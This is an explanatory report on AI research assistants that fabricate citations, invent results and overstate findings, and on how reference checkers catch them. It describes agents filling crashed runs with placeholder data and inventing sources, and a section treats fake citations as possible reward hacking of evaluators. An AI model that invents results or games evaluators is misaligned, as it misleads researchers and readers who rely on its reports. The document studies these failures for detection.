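# Fabricated citations, invented data and overclaimed results from AI research assistants: how to catch them and what it costs

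## How AI research assistants work and why they invent sources and results

An AI research assistant is a computer system that finds sources, analyses data or writes up findings. It may be a chatbot that answers questions about the medical literature, or a research agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to search, write and run code, and draft a paper. Systems that cover the whole path from idea to paper are often called AI scientists. All of these systems write fluent, correctly formatted text, and some of what they write is false. Computer scientists call a plausible falsehood a hallucination, but the word is too broad for a reader deciding whether to rely on a piece of work, because a nonexistent source and an overstated conclusion are different faults that need different checks.

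A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, cites an article by Alex Brown and James Wilson called "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection". Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, searched for the article in Google Scholar, DBLP and other major databases and did not find it. It is an invented reference, meaning a citation to a paper, case or report that does not exist. An invented result is a reported number or experiment that no recorded work produced. If a research agent tests a method on five datasets, the fifth run crashes, and the table in its paper still has five numbers, the fifth is invented. An overstated finding is a conclusion stronger, broader or newer than the evidence allows. People overstate findings too. For example, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025)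 concludes that "nearly two-thirds" of the references obtained from GPT-4o were false or inaccurate, but its own count is 35 invented and 64 inaccurate references out of 176, or 56%.

Some errors look like fabrication but involve real material. A corrupted reference points to a real work but has the wrong authors, title, year, venue or identifier. An unsupported citation names a real work, perhaps with every detail correct, for a claim the work does not make. A misattributed number comes from the agent's computations, but from a different experiment, metric or run than the one reported.

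Software can do part of the checking. Sometimes the checker is a language model that grades or audits another system's work, known as an LLM judge. Precision and recall measure how good a checker is. Precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the cases it looks for that it finds. If a list contains 16 invented references and a checker flags 10 entries, 8 of them rightly, its precision is 80% (8 of 10) and its recall is 50% (8 of 16).

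### How a language model writes a reference

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it on trillions of words, which gives each token a position in a space of many dimensions. Words that tend to occur together end up close to each other. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* gives the example of "dog", which lies near "puppy" and far from "dinosaur". During training, the model computes how likely each token is to come next in a text, and the training software adjusts the model when the prediction is wrong.

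The model uses the same computation to write. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. No step looks anything up. After "Brown and Wilson (2023)", a title is likely to follow, then a journal, a volume and page numbers, because millions of references in the training data use that order. The model therefore learns the form of a reference very well, but a particular fact, such as an article being in volume 54 rather than 45, may appear in the training data once or never.

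AI models often produce references that are correctly formatted but false. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and prescribed a strict data format. About 91% of the responses had the right format, but 50.3% of the references in them matched no work that the researchers' software could find. Grok 4 Fast kept to the format in 99% of its responses, but 80% of its references were false. A hand check of 400 rejected references confirmed that 392 were invalid, so faulty matching explains little of the result.

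Invented references also tend to change from one attempt to the next. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, real references recurred much more often than invented ones, and the most frequently repeated works were famous papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rarely reproduced the false references already circulating in the literature and generally produced different ones. Both findings fit better with models making up references on the spot than with models repeating somebody's earlier mistake.

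### What search and tools add

A system with retrieval first runs a search, then copies passages or records from the results into the model's input before the model writes. If the correct title and journal are in the input, the model is far more likely to output them. But it still generates the reference token by token, and most systems don't force those tokens to match the record.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry, the standard machine-readable form of a reference, for each. The models could search, and did so for 97.4% of the entries. They got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had every field right. Most of the remaining fields were missing or only partly correct, and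 1.8% of all fields were invented. Field accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy on page numbers fell the most, from 93.2% for famous papers to 41.4% for new ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch interpret this trend as evidence that models rely on memory even when they can search. They are probably partly right, but slow indexing by search engines must also contribute. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for papers from 2025 to 34.6% for papers from 2026, even though its training data ended before either year.

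A research agent alternates many times between writing and reading results. The model writes a search query, the software runs it and appends the results to the running text, and the model continues from there. The model may then write a program, which the software runs before appending the output or error message. At the end, the model drafts the paper from whatever the running text then contains. The work also leaves code, logs, result files and settings. These artifacts allow a reader to establish provenance, the record of which run or source a reported number or statement came from.

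Errors can occur at every step of this cycle. If a search finds nothing useful and the draft still needs a source, the model can invent one. If the search returns an incomplete record, the model may fill in the missing volume or page numbers from memory and corrupt the reference. An agent that has read only a paper's abstract may cite the paper for something that isn't in the full text. If a run crashes, an agent may replace the missing results with placeholder data. When an agent has dozens of figures to put in a table, it can copy one from the wrong log and so misattribute it. Overstatement happens most easily at the end, when the model condenses the results into an abstract and a conclusion.

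### The argument of Kalai and colleagues

The best-known explanation of why a model fills a gap when it could write "I don't know" is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. In one example, they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. The real one is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001.

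Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the distribution of language from a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid statements with the simpler task of telling valid statements from errors. They call this yes-or-no task Is-It-Valid. Its test set consists half of real text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half of randomly chosen errors. Any language model can act as the classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

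err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the model's error rate as a classifier, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's output that lie above the threshold.

In the proof of the bound, A is the set of statements whose probability under the model is above the threshold, 1/|E|. The classifier is wrong when it rejects a valid statement outside A or accepts an error inside A. Because half the test set is valid and half is false, 2 × err_iiv equals the share of real text outside A plus the share of all possible errors that are inside A. Each error inside A has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors inside A is at most the probability that the model produces one of them. The share of real text outside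 A is at most δ more than the share of the model's output outside A. That output consists of errors and valid statements, and the valid statements have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The errors inside and outside A together make up err, so 2 × err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ.

Both corrections tend to be small. One is small for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates to one right date. The other is small because training itself calibrates the model. If the model placed too much or too little probability above the threshold, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions, and training pushes towards such improvements. A pretrained model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

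Facts seen once come in at this point. Some facts follow no pattern, so that no amount of other knowledge helps to work them out. Birthdays are like this, and so are page numbers and the digital object identifiers (DOIs) that publishers assign to articles. For such facts Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr = |S|/N, where N is the number of training examples and |S| the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once among them. The idea goes back to Alan Turing: the fraction of a sample that consists of things seen only once is a good estimate of the probability that the next thing will be entirely new. With a probability of at least 99%,

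err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Take birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples. The two numerical corrections come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples the correction for sample size alone is 90 points and the bound is empty. The paper also gives an algorithm whose error rate comes close to the singleton rate, so for large samples the bound is nearly exact.

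After pretraining comes post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant. Here the argument is about incentives. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess then costs nothing and sometimes wins. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded in this way. They propose a penalty for mistakes that each question states openly. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score of answering is

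p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Guessing pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold t. The table gives the expected score for different levels of confidence. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score at 30% confidence | at 60% | at 80% | at 95% |
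|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.30 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

Under ordinary grading, a model with a 30% chance of producing the right reference scores higher on average by always guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when a search finds no clear answer.

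### How well the argument holds up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) builds on a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala. According to *Innovation* (2026), the earlier framework defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The earlier framework also leaves out prompts. The 2025 paper fixes most of these problems by including prompts and the answer "I don't know", and by letting any set of statements count as errors.

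A more serious limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorems apply only to pretrained models. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise writes "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is badly calibrated as a model of language. For the assistants that people actually use, the explanation therefore depends mostly on the argument about grading, which is less well supported. A survey of benchmarks shows what the scores reward, but not whether optimising for those scores produces the invented references, and several of the post-training methods that the paper cites have reduced hallucinations.

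*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a pre-registered test of a related cause, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In preference tuning, evaluators compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A false citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not check it. If difficulty were the whole explanation, invention would depend only on how hard a citation is to produce. The test follows the same base models through successive stages of post-training, so a rise in invention from stage to stage would point to the reward. The most informative questions have a real but obscure source as their answer. The cause matters in practice because credit for "I don't know" on benchmarks would do little if evaluators still preferred answers that merely look well sourced.

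Models' behavior when they can decline is at least consistent with the grading argument. In the biomedical comparison, only two of 26 models declined a substantial share of the requests. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest rate of invention and answered only about half the requests.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, argues instead that the fault is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", but his evidence does not establish this. He gave ten models the same topics with and without a request for references. Without the request, 3,030 responses contained no formal citations. A model that writes no citations cannot invent any, so the comparison shows when citations appear but does not explain why so many of them are false.

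The prediction about rare facts is easier to test. Linardon and colleagues tested it in June 2025 with three mental disorders that differ in how well known and how heavily researched they are: major depressive disorder, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. For each disorder, they had GPT-4o write a general review and a specialised review of digital treatments, each in a new session and with at least 20 references. They searched for all 176 references in Google Scholar, Scopus, PubMed, WorldCat and, where needed, the journal's own issues.

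Invented references made up 6% of those on depression (4 of 68), 28% on binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). The difference between the disorders was statistically significant (P = .001). Specialised reviews had a higher rate of invented references than general ones (24% against 17%), but this could be chance. Specialisation had a clear effect only for binge eating disorder, where the rate rose from 17% to 46%; for body dysmorphic disorder, the rate was lower in specialised reviews. Of the 141 real references, 64 contained at least one error, most often in the DOI. Of the 33 DOIs given for invented references, 21 worked but led to unrelated articles.

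These numbers fit the theory, but the study has limits. Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt once on a single model and could not measure how often a given article appears in the training data. Their significance test also treats the 176 references as independent, although they came from only six texts, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The larger studies point in the same direction. In *GhostCite*, the share of false references rose with the stated year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. All ten models in Naser's study invented more references when he asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones.

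### How often current models invent references

Early measurements are now mostly of historical interest. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. There is little sign of a steady decline since then in models without search. In the biomedical comparison first published in 2026, 35.3% of the five models' responses contained an invented reference and 31.8% were correct in every field. Newer models are not always better. In Naser's audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fabrication rate of 56.8%, compared with 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5.

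Systems with search have produced lower figures, though in different units. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the web addresses that ten systems from 2025 cited in answer to research questions. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy, so a real page that went offline before being archived would also count. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of the chatbot on orthopaedic guidelines. Of the chatbot's 2,736 references, 195 were invented and fewer than half were entirely correct.

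| Source | What it tested | Search | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models, 40 fields of computer science | on and off | 14.2% to 94.9% of references |
| Naser | 10 models, four fields | off | 11.4% to 56.8% of references |
| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* | 26 models, biomedicine | off | 10.2% to 98.4% of responses |
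| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5, orthopaedics | default settings | 7.1% of references |
| Rao and colleagues | 10 search-equipped models and agents | on | 3.0% to 13.3% of web addresses |

Rates of fabricated citations vary so much by model and field that an average would mean little. *GhostCite* tested 13 models and found that the rate across them was 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. DeepSeek had the lowest overall rate, but its rate was still 52.5% in one field, compared with 2.6% in computer vision.

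Search may not explain the whole difference between the upper and lower rows, because the studies tested different models on different tasks. Xu and colleagues compared the same models with and without search and found no consistent effect. But their search condition also asked the models to reason step by step and ran through a third-party service, so their result is weak evidence about the search built into commercial products.

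More elaborate systems do not necessarily cite more reliably, either. Rao and colleagues report that "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with simple search. Google's agent accounts for most of that gap. It supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, but they could not verify this from outside.

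Medical comparisons give some support to the idea that linking citations closely to search reduces fabrication. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, was the only tool that invented no citations in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, all 47 of OpenEvidence's references were verifiable, while DeepSeek invented 13 of 39 and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of 33. These are small samples.

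The length of the list also matters. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry and nine on one emerging topic. One would expect this if a model first lists the works it can find or recall and then has to fill the remaining places.

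*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents a sharp rise in non-existent references in published papers. It treats the rates found in laboratory experiments as a likely upper bound for published papers, because authors catch some false references before publication.

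## Checking that every cited work exists

A reader deciding whether to rely on a document can start by comparing each entry in its reference list with outside records of published work, because a work that nobody wrote cannot support a claim. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two entries from a 2025 computing education paper that this check should catch. One credits Andrew Luxton-Reilly with "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", on pages 36–42 of a 2020 conference volume. Denny and colleagues, who include Luxton-Reilly, found no work with that title, and no article in the volume begins on page 36. The other entry has the title of a real paper, "Conversing with Copilot", but gives the wrong year and names three people who did not write it. A search for titles alone would catch the invented reference but miss the corrupted one.

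### The procedure

The software first finds the reference list and splits it into entries. This is easy with a BibTeX file and much harder with a PDF. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences. In pilot tests, GROBID, a program that extracts references from scholarly PDFs, sometimes recovered only about ten of fifty references when the list ran over several pages. Isolating the reference section first with text recognition gave better results. References lost at this stage are never checked, but comparing the number of entries in the checker's report with the number in the document can reveal the loss.

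The next step is parsing, which divides each entry into title, authors, venue, year and identifier. Parsing errors can make a real reference look invented, because the software then searches for a title that the document never contained. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reports that 939 of 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on AI could not be traced, but attributes 78.5% of those failures to garbled text and only 5.1% to pure invention. These shares are rough, since İlter inferred the cause from how closely the titles matched. Some faults were clear, such as 29 DOIs that broke off after "10.48550/ar". Other checkers parse with a language model, which handles unusual formats better but may divide the same entry differently on two runs.

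Once the fields are separated, the software looks up the work by its DOI, arXiv number or PubMed number, which should lead to exactly one record. If the entry has no identifier, it searches for the title in an index such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or DBLP. No index covers everything. When Rao and Callison-Burch assembled the correct records for their experiment, DBLP, a computer science index, matched 87.4% of the papers on AI but only 8.8% of those on quantum computing. PubMed matched 59.2% of the papers from ten medical journals.

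A title search usually returns something similar, so the software needs a rule for what counts as the same title. Sakai and colleagues used

similarity = 1 − d/L

where d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. They sent a reference to a human checker if no title in the indexes reached 0.9. "Deep leaning" differs from "Deep learning" by one character in 13, which gives 0.92, so the misprint passes. A second misprint would lower the score to 0.85 and raise a flag. Long titles have the opposite problem. Eight characters of an 80-character title can change before the score drops below 0.9, which is enough to turn one version of a technical report into another that does not exist.

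The software should then compare the authors, year, venue and identifier with the record it found. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker on the AtomGPT website that combines three similarity scores, each from 0 to 100:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The tool labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. In a test on 100 known hallucinated references, the average title score was 62.4, because many of the titles resembled real ones. The author score was close to zero for nearly all the references the tool flagged. The author score is therefore a better indicator of a hallucinated reference than the title score, although the formula gives it less than half the weight.

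The formula can also score a reference too high when the parser finds no authors. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors and journal scores 60, or "partial", if the parser finds the authors. If it finds none, the tool uses the title score in place of the author score, and the same reference scores 85, or "verified". Checking the author comparison itself is safer than relying on the combined score.

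A mismatch in the author names does not show that a reference is false, either. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed to disagree with the record in the ACM Digital Library, a large computer science archive. In 229 cases, the reference was correct and the archive's record was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were committee or working-group reports, which people cite in many ways. Only 225 had a real error in the author names, most often a missing name.

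References that fail the first lookup should go to a second index. Denny and colleagues could not match 904 references to computing education venues in the ACM archive, but Semantic Scholar had matching titles for 665 of them. Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references. They matched 95.1% in a combined index and looked for the rest in Google Scholar, which now has some invented entries.

Many of the references that remain unmatched after two lookups are real. Blog posts, news articles, software repositories and technical reports are often absent from scholarly indexes. Fuzzy matching can also wrongly pair such a source with an academic paper that has a similar title, which was one reason Denny and colleagues discarded 450 of their original 1,278 author mismatches. Foreign-language works are hard to match when the reference has a translated title and the index has the original, because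 a character-by-character comparison finds almost nothing in common. The studies here deal mostly with computer science papers in English, so they give little idea of how often that happens.

In the last step, a person searches for the work. If the reference gave a link, identifier, page number or venue, Sakai and colleagues followed it; otherwise they searched the web for the title. They classified a reference as hallucinated only if they found no corresponding paper, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, matched no reliable source. The cited volume is the most useful place to look, because finding a different article on the cited pages is positive evidence that the reference is wrong, while a failed search shows only that nobody has found the work.

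### What invented and corrupted references look like

GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 references from 53 papers that the company's staff confirmed as hallucinated. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted these references by their most obvious fault.

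| Ansari's category | Share | Example | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real IEEE journal | Search for the title or open the cited volume |
| Partial corruption | 27% | The real paper "MuSR" with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference | Compare every field with the record |
| Hijacked identifier | 4% | A paper on "few-shot learning with EFL" whose arXiv number belongs to another paper | Follow the link and read the title there |
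| Unfilled placeholder | 2% | A benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" | Read the entry |
| Plausible invented title | 1% | An article on interpretability that fits its supposed author's field | Check the author's list of publications |

The categories overlap. Ansari found a plausible invented title as a secondary fault in 63 of the 100 references and a hijacked identifier in 29. A working link is therefore weak evidence that a reference is genuine, because it may lead to a different real paper and a hurried reviewer may not notice.

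Ansari reports that all 100 references had several faults at once. This result comes partly from the coding procedure, which assigned every reference both a primary and a secondary category. GPTZero's comments still support the general point, since they typically note that neither the title nor the authors match and that the cited volume has no such article. But one person did the coding, largely from those comments, and the sample contains only references that GPTZero's software had caught, so subtler corruption may be more common than the table suggests.

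In some of the references, every detail is real, but the details come from different papers. One credits "DeepFM", a paper on predicting clicks, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba at a 2015 conference, but the authors, date and venue belong to another paper. Looking up each field separately would not reveal the error, so a checker has to confirm that all the fields match the same record.

Ansari also suggests that one invented reference came from contaminated training data, because an earlier preprint contained the same entry. But the preprint is probably an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper, since both have "NFL-BA" in their titles and concern the same method. If so, the authors carried the error over from their own draft.

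### Errors in references to real papers

A checker also has to tolerate ordinary mistakes in citations of real papers. In Rao and Callison-Burch's BibTeX experiment, about half of the entries the three models wrote for real papers had an error in at least one field.

The 931 papers came from 40 journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They included highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, little-cited papers from 2015 to 2025, and new papers from 2025 and 2026. A paper often exists as both a preprint and a journal article, so Rao and Callison-Burch accepted a field if it matched any version. Fixed rules settled 93.6% of the fields. A language model judged the rest, and a human annotator agreed with it on 80.4% of a sample of 521 judgements.

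| Field | Correct, all papers | Highly cited papers | New papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Entry type | 91.1% | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

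The rows for titles and authors are misleading. Most of the title errors were small differences in form that do not stop a reader from finding the paper. The figure for authors is too favourable because the main test compared only the first author's surname, which was already in the prompt. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy fell to 79.6%.

Most faulty entries still pointed to the right paper. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, 895 had only one or two faulty fields. The model had clearly substituted a different paper in only 14, and the remaining 463 had three or more faulty fields but no clear substitution. Errors in the identifying fields tended to occur together. When the year was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 91% of the time. A wrong issue number alone is weak evidence of a substituted paper. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that comparing the author,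 venue and year is enough to detect one.

They also tested a remedy called clibib, a small program that retrieves the publisher's record for a DOI or other identifier without using a language model. In one test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call clibib while writing an entry. The share of fields they got right rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong. In the other, all three models first wrote an entry as before and then revised it against the clibib record. The share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the correct fields became wrong.

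The second gain is probably overstated. Rao and Callison-Burch used clibib for both the remedy and much of the answer key. Their published algorithm also takes the link or DOI for the lookup from the paper's metadata, whereas in the first version the model had to find it. In everyday use, nobody supplies the right DOI in advance. Once the paper has been found, it is still better to copy the reference from the publisher's record than to let a model write it.

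The experiment also indicates how often lookups fail for real papers. When the models called clibib themselves, 11.1% of lookups returned nothing, and the figure for AI papers was 18.2%. Some of those failures may have come from poor queries, but a checker that treated every failed lookup as a fabricated citation would wrongly flag many real papers.

### How well the available checkers work

The best independent comparison is *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* by Badalova and Mayr (2026). They ran five free checkers on three documents with 104 references. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and judged the other 33 problematic. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

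| Checker | Problems found | Real references wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 47% | 97% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 48% | 94% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 51% | 88% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 31% | 73% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 47% | 55% |

HalRef did worse on this test than flagging all 104 references without checking them, which would have given a precision of 32% and a recall of 100%. Hallucinator had the best precision, but about half of its flags were wrong. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document. "Problematic" also covered wrong DOIs, mismatched venues and errors in publication status, so the table does not show how well the tools find invented references alone.

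This matters most for RefChecker. In *Phantom References*, its developers Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) count only nonexistent works and seriously wrong author lists as hallucinated, and deliberately ignore differences in year or venue. RefChecker tries several indexes, then searches the web for any references it hasn't resolved. It probably does better on the task they defined than on Badalova and Mayr's broader one, but confirming that would need an independent test.

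Developers' own figures are harder to use. Neralla and colleagues report that the AtomGPT checker flagged 94 of GPTZero's 100 false references, but it labelled only 66 "likely hallucinated" and gave the other 28 the more cautious label "partial". They tested no real references, so the precision is unknown, and another automated checker had already found all 100 of the false ones. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) reports that the tool takes at most 35 seconds per paper and detects known cases from one conference, which is not a measurement of recall.

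GPTZero claims to catch 99 of every 100 flawed citations and admits to a higher rate of false positives. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that GPTZero caught 338 of 467 faulty references from real manuscripts, or 72%, and the same share of 2,500 that the researchers had made by altering genuine references. The researchers have a competing tool, and they define a fake more strictly, since a single inconsistent field can be enough. GPTZero deliberately ignores mistakes that a person might plausibly make, so part of the gap comes from the definitions. Even so, 72% is the more cautious figure to plan with.

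Asking a general-purpose chatbot to check the list is a poor substitute. According to the technology news site The Decoder, models such as GPT-5.2 detected many of the fake references in the CiteAudit benchmark but also flagged nearly half of the real ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision depends on how common invented references are in the material, as well as on the checker. If p is the share of references that are invented, r the checker's recall and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then

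precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references in arXiv papers in 2025 were invented, as Badalova and Mayr report. At about that rate, 10,000 references would include 40 invented ones. A checker that finds 90% of the invented references would flag 36 of them. If it also flags 1.5% of the 9,960 real references, it would add about 149 false flags. Only 36 of the roughly 185 flags, or 19%, would be correct.

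Now suppose that a second lookup clears nine in ten of the false flags and none of the correct ones. About 15 false flags remain beside the 36 correct ones, and precision rises to about 71%. The same checker gives very different results on other material:

| Invented per 10,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | After the second lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 150 | 6% | 38% |
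| 40 | 36 | 149 | 19% | 71% |
| 200 | 180 | 147 | 55% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 120 | 94% | 99% |

The bottom row resembles a reference list straight from a chatbot without search, where a flag is very likely to be right. The second row is more realistic for a published paper, so a single flag there is only a reason to look further.

A false-flag rate of 1.5% is also optimistic for the free tools. In Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker flagged 51% of the real references. At that rate, it would raise more than 5,000 false flags in a set of 10,000 references of which 40 were faulty, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

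The second lookup helps as much as assumed in the example only if its errors are independent of the first lookup's errors. If the parser garbled the title, a second index will not find it either, so the second search should start again from the printed reference. A fabricated reference can also pass the check if it matches an invented entry in the index.

Several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence of a hallucinated reference than one flag. Sakai and colleagues manually checked 2,950 papers with at least one flagged reference and confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295, or 10%. The share was 5% for papers with one flag, 14% for two, 41% for three and 61% for four. If each flag independently had a 5% chance of being a hallucinated reference, only about 20% of papers with four flags would contain one. According to Sakai and colleagues, parsing errors seldom occur several times in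 one reference list. An author who pastes in one invented reference, however, may well have pasted in others.

A person has to confirm each flagged reference before anyone accuses an author of fabrication. Even at 71% precision, almost three in ten flagged references are real, and a journal that automatically rejected papers over them would punish authors for citing obscure reports or using an awkward PDF template.

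Confirming that a reference is false doesn't show how it got into the paper. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy faulty entries from Google Scholar or a reference manager, and they advise against penalties on this evidence alone. After GPTZero published its list, one team of authors replied that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference and named the work they had meant to cite, which had the same first author but a different title. PLOS, a scientific publisher, does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, its head of publication ethics told Retraction Watch for *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. The sensible first step is to send the author the reference and ask for a copy of the source.

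## Invented references in published science and who catches them

Reference-checking software can still measure a trend when most of its flags are wrong. If ordinary errors make it flag about the same share of references every year, a sudden rise needs another explanation. Zhao and colleagues used this reasoning in May 2026 to estimate how many invented references have reached the scientific literature.

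### The audit of 111 million references

The researchers collected 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three of them hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. arXiv covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv covers biology, and SSRN covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and the researchers took a random 10% of its papers from 2020 to 2025.

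The software looked for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which left 4.9% of the references unmatched. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, and the unmatched share fell to 2.33%. Extracting the remaining titles again, more carefully, lowered it to 1.54%. The last step was a Google Scholar search, in which Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if they found a clearly matching record or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

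The references that remain unmatched include real works that no index covers and titles that the software garbled, so Zhao and colleagues did not try to identify the invented ones. The unmatched share was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they treated that level as the normal error rate. They used any later increase above it as their estimate of invented references. If, for instance, 0.5% of references had no match in 2021 and 0.9% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of references in 2025 were invented. (The actual calculation uses a regression.) The method gives a rate for a whole archive but cannot show that any particular reference is false.

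| Archive | Papers | References | Share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
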